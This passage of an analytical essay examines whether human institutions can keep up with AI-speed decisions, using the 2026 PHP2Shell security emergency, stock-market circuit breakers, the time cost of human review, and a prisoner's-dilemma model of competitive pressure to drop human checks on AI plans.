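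Companies that controlled their own code moved faster. In May, Anthropic wrote that a release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both are Glasswing success stories that Anthropic chose to publicise, but they fit the port example. A company that finds the flaw, decides on the repair and ships it can speed up the whole process, whereas Anthropic can speed up only finding the flaw when the code belongs to somebody else.

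### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer found the first signs of one flaw in 2024. Each possible repair had drawbacks, the security team decided by consensus, and work stalled repeatedly for months.

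AI-assisted research then made the danger clear. A security firm began an audit on July 30, 2026, and within 12 days one of its researchers showed how attackers could use the flaw. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that same day. The fixes came out 71 days later, on October 21, even though the foundation's security staff had made the work their top priority and eventually worked around the clock.

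The team spent part of that time giving large web hosts the fixes before the public announcement. It also had many other reports to handle. From July 1 to mid-October, it published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before the report gets a verdict. The team sorts reports with help from AI, which also helps outsiders write more of them.

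*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaw to October 17. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. People can do this within hours because it requires one decision and no understanding of the flaw. But it also cuts off everyone who needs the site. A hospital that shut down its ordering system would be safe from attack but unable to order medicine.

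By October 26, attackers had succeeded against researchers' decoy servers, but nobody had reported widespread exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. On October 30, attackers began a campaign against organisations that hadn't installed the fixes, in some cases to destroy data (Jones, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaw exploited in chained attacks targeting unpatched Check Point gateways*).

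It is hard to tell how much the human response achieved. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) was still asking in early December whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) credits the private distribution of fixes but also luck, because the flaws were difficult to exploit. The same response might fail if the next flaw is easier to exploit. Greig cites an estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems may never be fixed.

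Broader figures suggest that defenders are usually slower than attackers. The ratings company Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to repair flaws that attackers are known to use, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. Attackers start using 71% of the flaws they exploit within a week of disclosure, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. The second figure comes from Rapid7, which sells security products, and the two samples differ. But differences in counting would not easily explain a gap of almost three months.

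### Rules set in advance

People don't have to think as fast as a machine if they have already decided what should happen. Those who run stock markets learned this from the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices fell and recovered within minutes.

US regulators reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. An investment firm's program was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of share prices. The program adjusted its sales to trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. At 2:45 p.m., an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and began to recover. But more than 20,000 trades in individual shares went through at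 prices at least 60% away from the shares' earlier values, and the exchanges later cancelled those trades.

Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares. They also tightened the rule for the whole market, so that trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, and each time trading resumed in an orderly way. Because the rule was set in advance, nobody had to recognise the emergency and persuade others to act while prices were falling.

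Halts have also caused trouble. On August 24, 2015, nearly 1,300 separate pauses in US shares and funds made it hard to work out what some funds were worth. A badly chosen threshold can cause panic selling, which halts are meant to prevent. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and dropped it within a week because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped.

An exchange can enforce a halt because every trade passes through its computers. The PHP developers also had a rule, set in advance, that nobody would reveal the flaws before the release date. But they depended on dozens of organisations to keep it, and attackers had never agreed to it. The rule worked for about two months. Then, according to the PHP Foundation, details leaked, the security firm published a video by mistake, and a software distributor released the fix early.

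For the closed port, a useful rule might stop any planner from buying more than a month's supply of a drug without approval. The rule would work if every order went through one purchasing system, but if hospitals could also buy directly from suppliers, a planner could avoid it that way. A fixed rule can also fail in a situation its authors didn't foresee, such as an outbreak that requires three months' supply.

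### People with AI of their own

Human planners will also have AI, so the realistic comparison is often between a machine working alone and people who use a similar machine but check its plans. How much checking slows them down depends on how long the other steps take. If the AI revises a plan in six minutes and a person needs another 30 to review it, the revision takes six times as long with review as without it, but the review adds little to the total time if carrying out the plan takes weeks.

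| Wait for the outside world | Machine alone | Machine and reviewer | Extra time from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10.1 hours | 10.6 hours | 5% |
| 1 hour | 1.1 hours | 1.6 hours | 45% |
| None | 0.1 hours | 0.6 hours | 500% |

A reviewer adds relatively little delay when trucks and suppliers take ten hours to respond, and may prevent a serious mistake. But if everything else happens inside computers, the team that checks its plans completes one revision for every six by a rival that doesn't.

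This reply therefore works well for the hospital plan and poorly for trading or network defense. It also assumes that both sides have AI of about the same quality. It may weaken as AI improves, as happened in chess. In the years after 2005, strong teams of people and engines could beat engines playing alone, but engines are now so good that a human partner adds little. People should remain useful for longer in planning, because they know things that no computer has recorded and can say what the plan is for.

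The reviewer also has to actually check the plan. Someone with 30 minutes to approve a plan built on thousands of documents will probably read the AI's summary instead. If the summary leaves out a doubtful supplier, the reviewer may approve the plan without knowing about the problem.

### Whether institutions limit the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI will change society gradually, over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from adoption, which moves only as fast as people and organisations can change their habits. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners had rearranged the building and the work. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, and they think much human work will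 become supervising AI.

Genewein and colleagues also take this possibility seriously, along with the possibility of much faster change. The PHP emergency supports part of the first possibility. The researchers took 12 days to show how dangerous the flaw was, but PHP took another 71 to release the fix, and many website owners may never install it.

But slow institutions limit the pace of a contest only if both sides have to go through them. A regulator can delay a new drug because nobody may sell it without permission. Attackers don't need permission to break into a server, so slow repairs give them more time.

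Institutions can also move quickly when they have a strong reason to, as drug regulators did in 2020. Adoption can be very fast where mistakes do little harm and no outsider has to approve the change. Anthropic, for example, handed most of its code-writing to Claude in little more than a year. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and construction, and weakest for work done entirely on a computer.

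### When competition rewards removing the human step

Organizations are more likely to keep a human check when skipping it brings no advantage. Suppose two hospital networks want the same refrigerated trucks, which are worth $50,000 to whichever books them first. If both use a human check, or neither does, each has a 50% chance of getting the trucks. If only one skips the check, it gets them 90% of the time. An unchecked plan has a 2% chance of containing an error that costs $400,000, for an average loss of $8,000. The table gives the first network's average gain.

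| | Rival checks | Rival skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| First network checks | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| First network skips the check | $37,000 | $17,000 |

The first network gains $12,000 by skipping the check, whatever the rival does. The rival has the same incentive, so both skip it and end up with $17,000 each, when they could have had $25,000 each if both had checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

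Skipping the check saves money unless the average loss from errors exceeds $20,000, which here means an error rate above 5%. The check therefore becomes more tempting to remove as planners become more reliable. If patients, rather than the network, bear the losses from errors, the network may skip the check even when errors are common.

Developers face a similar choice with security flaws. Genewein and colleagues observe that tasks AI can't yet do become bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them too. When Anthropic couldn't check its findings fast enough, it sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything, leaving them to do the checking.

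Automating the repairs as well introduced errors, at least in mid-2026. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of the time to repair six difficult flaws. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use or changed how the program behaved. Better models have since come out, so the error rate is probably lower now, but a lower error rate also makes it tempting to stop checking the repairs.

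Competition doesn't always favour the less careful competitor. California suspended the permits of the self-driving car company Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, kept growing. The penalty worked because the accident was visible, the company was easy to identify and a regulator could take its cars off the road.

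Another remedy is to reduce the advantage of being slightly faster. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed that exchanges collect orders and match them in batches at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second, so that traders would compete on price and gain little from being a microsecond faster. A trucking firm could similarly collect requests for an hour and then give its trucks to the hospitals that need them most. Each network would then have time for a 30-minute check without losing its place.

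Someone must be able to impose such a rule on everyone. The trucking firm can because it owns the trucks, and a stock exchange can because it runs the market, but no one has that power over two opposing armies. Some of the machine-made attack plans in the US Air Force's DASH-2 experiment would not have worked. Even so, a commander who expects the enemy to act on unchecked plans within seconds has a strong reason to stop checking too, unless both sides can agree to keep people involved and each can verify that the other is doing so.
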